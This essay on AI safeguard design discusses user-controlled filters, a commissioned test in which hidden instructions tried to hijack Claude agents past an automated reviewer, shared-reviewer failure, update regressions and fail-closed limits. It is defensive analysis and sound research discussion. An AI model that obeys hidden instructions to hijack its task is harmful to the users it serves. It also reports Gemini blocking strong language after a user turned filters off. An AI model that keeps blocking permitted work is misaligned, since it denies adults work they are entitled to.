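Adults may resent a company that decides what protection they need. RandomGuy, a writer on Google's developer forum, complains in *Gemini 2.5 Pro and FlashThink limitations* that Gemini still blocks strong language after he has turned the filters off, and argues that people turn them off because they understand them. The complaint is persuasive when only the person choosing is at risk. A novelist's violent scene harms hardly anyone, so an adult should be able to write one. The case for overriding a user's choice is much stronger when an agent could leak a customer's records. Defaults are also less paternalistic than mandates, since every product needs initial settings and the user can change them.

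Companies may also choose the defaults that suit them. Google's looser filters make its models get in developers' way less, and Anthropic's reviewer lets customers get more work out of Claude. Each company therefore has a reason to interpret the evidence in favour of its default, though this doesn't show that the default is wrong. Outside tests help only partly, because the company usually picks the tester and decides what to publish.

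Good results in safeguard tests can mislead. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack recent Claude models through hidden instructions while the automated reviewer was on, and none succeeded. But with the reviewer off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average. The result therefore mostly reflects the models' own resistance and provides very little evidence of what the reviewer adds. Regulators could reduce this problem by requiring companies to report results against a common set of planted dangers.

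A more serious worry is that one automated reviewer can fail for everyone at once. If the same dangerous command reached 1,000 users who each had a 13.6% chance of noticing it, about 136 would refuse, and their refusals could alert the company. But if they all relied on the same automated reviewer, and the command exploited a flaw in it, the reviewer might allow the command on every computer. Staufer and colleagues point to a similar risk in the models, since nearly all the agents they studied relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini.

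Updates can also make a safeguard miss attacks it used to catch. Anthropic hired Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, to attack its reviewer with synthetic examples, and then strengthened the reviewer. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but it missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Most users probably benefited, but those who faced one of the newly missed attacks were worse off and had no way of knowing.

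The best protection against a shared failure is a limit that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. A sandbox still restricts an agent when the reviewer is wrong, and a daily spending cap limits the losses from small purchases that a shopping assistant makes without confirmation. The system should also stop if the reviewer stops working. Claude Code, for example, denies an action if Anthropic's server should have reviewed it but returns no verdict. Companies can release a new reviewer to a small share of users first and keep sending a random sample of its decisions to people to check.

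That last measure also bears on a slower harm. People who stop checking an agent's work may lose the skill to do it, and managers may stop giving them the time or authority to object. The studies of coding agents haven't measured this loss. Asking people to approve every command is a poor way to preserve skill, since most hardly read the commands. They would probably learn more from examining a few difficult cases properly and finding out afterwards whether they were right. For this skill to matter, they also need the power to stop the system without justifying the delay.

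Finally, some people have good reasons to turn a safeguard off. A moderator may need a summary of hateful messages, and a lawyer may need an analysis of violent evidence. Microsoft lets users of its Copilot assistant turn off harmful content protection within a conversation if an administrator has allowed it. This keeps the exception narrow, but it leaves out workers whose administrators never considered the request. A company that offers such a switch should therefore give people a way to ask for it and record how often administrators refuse.
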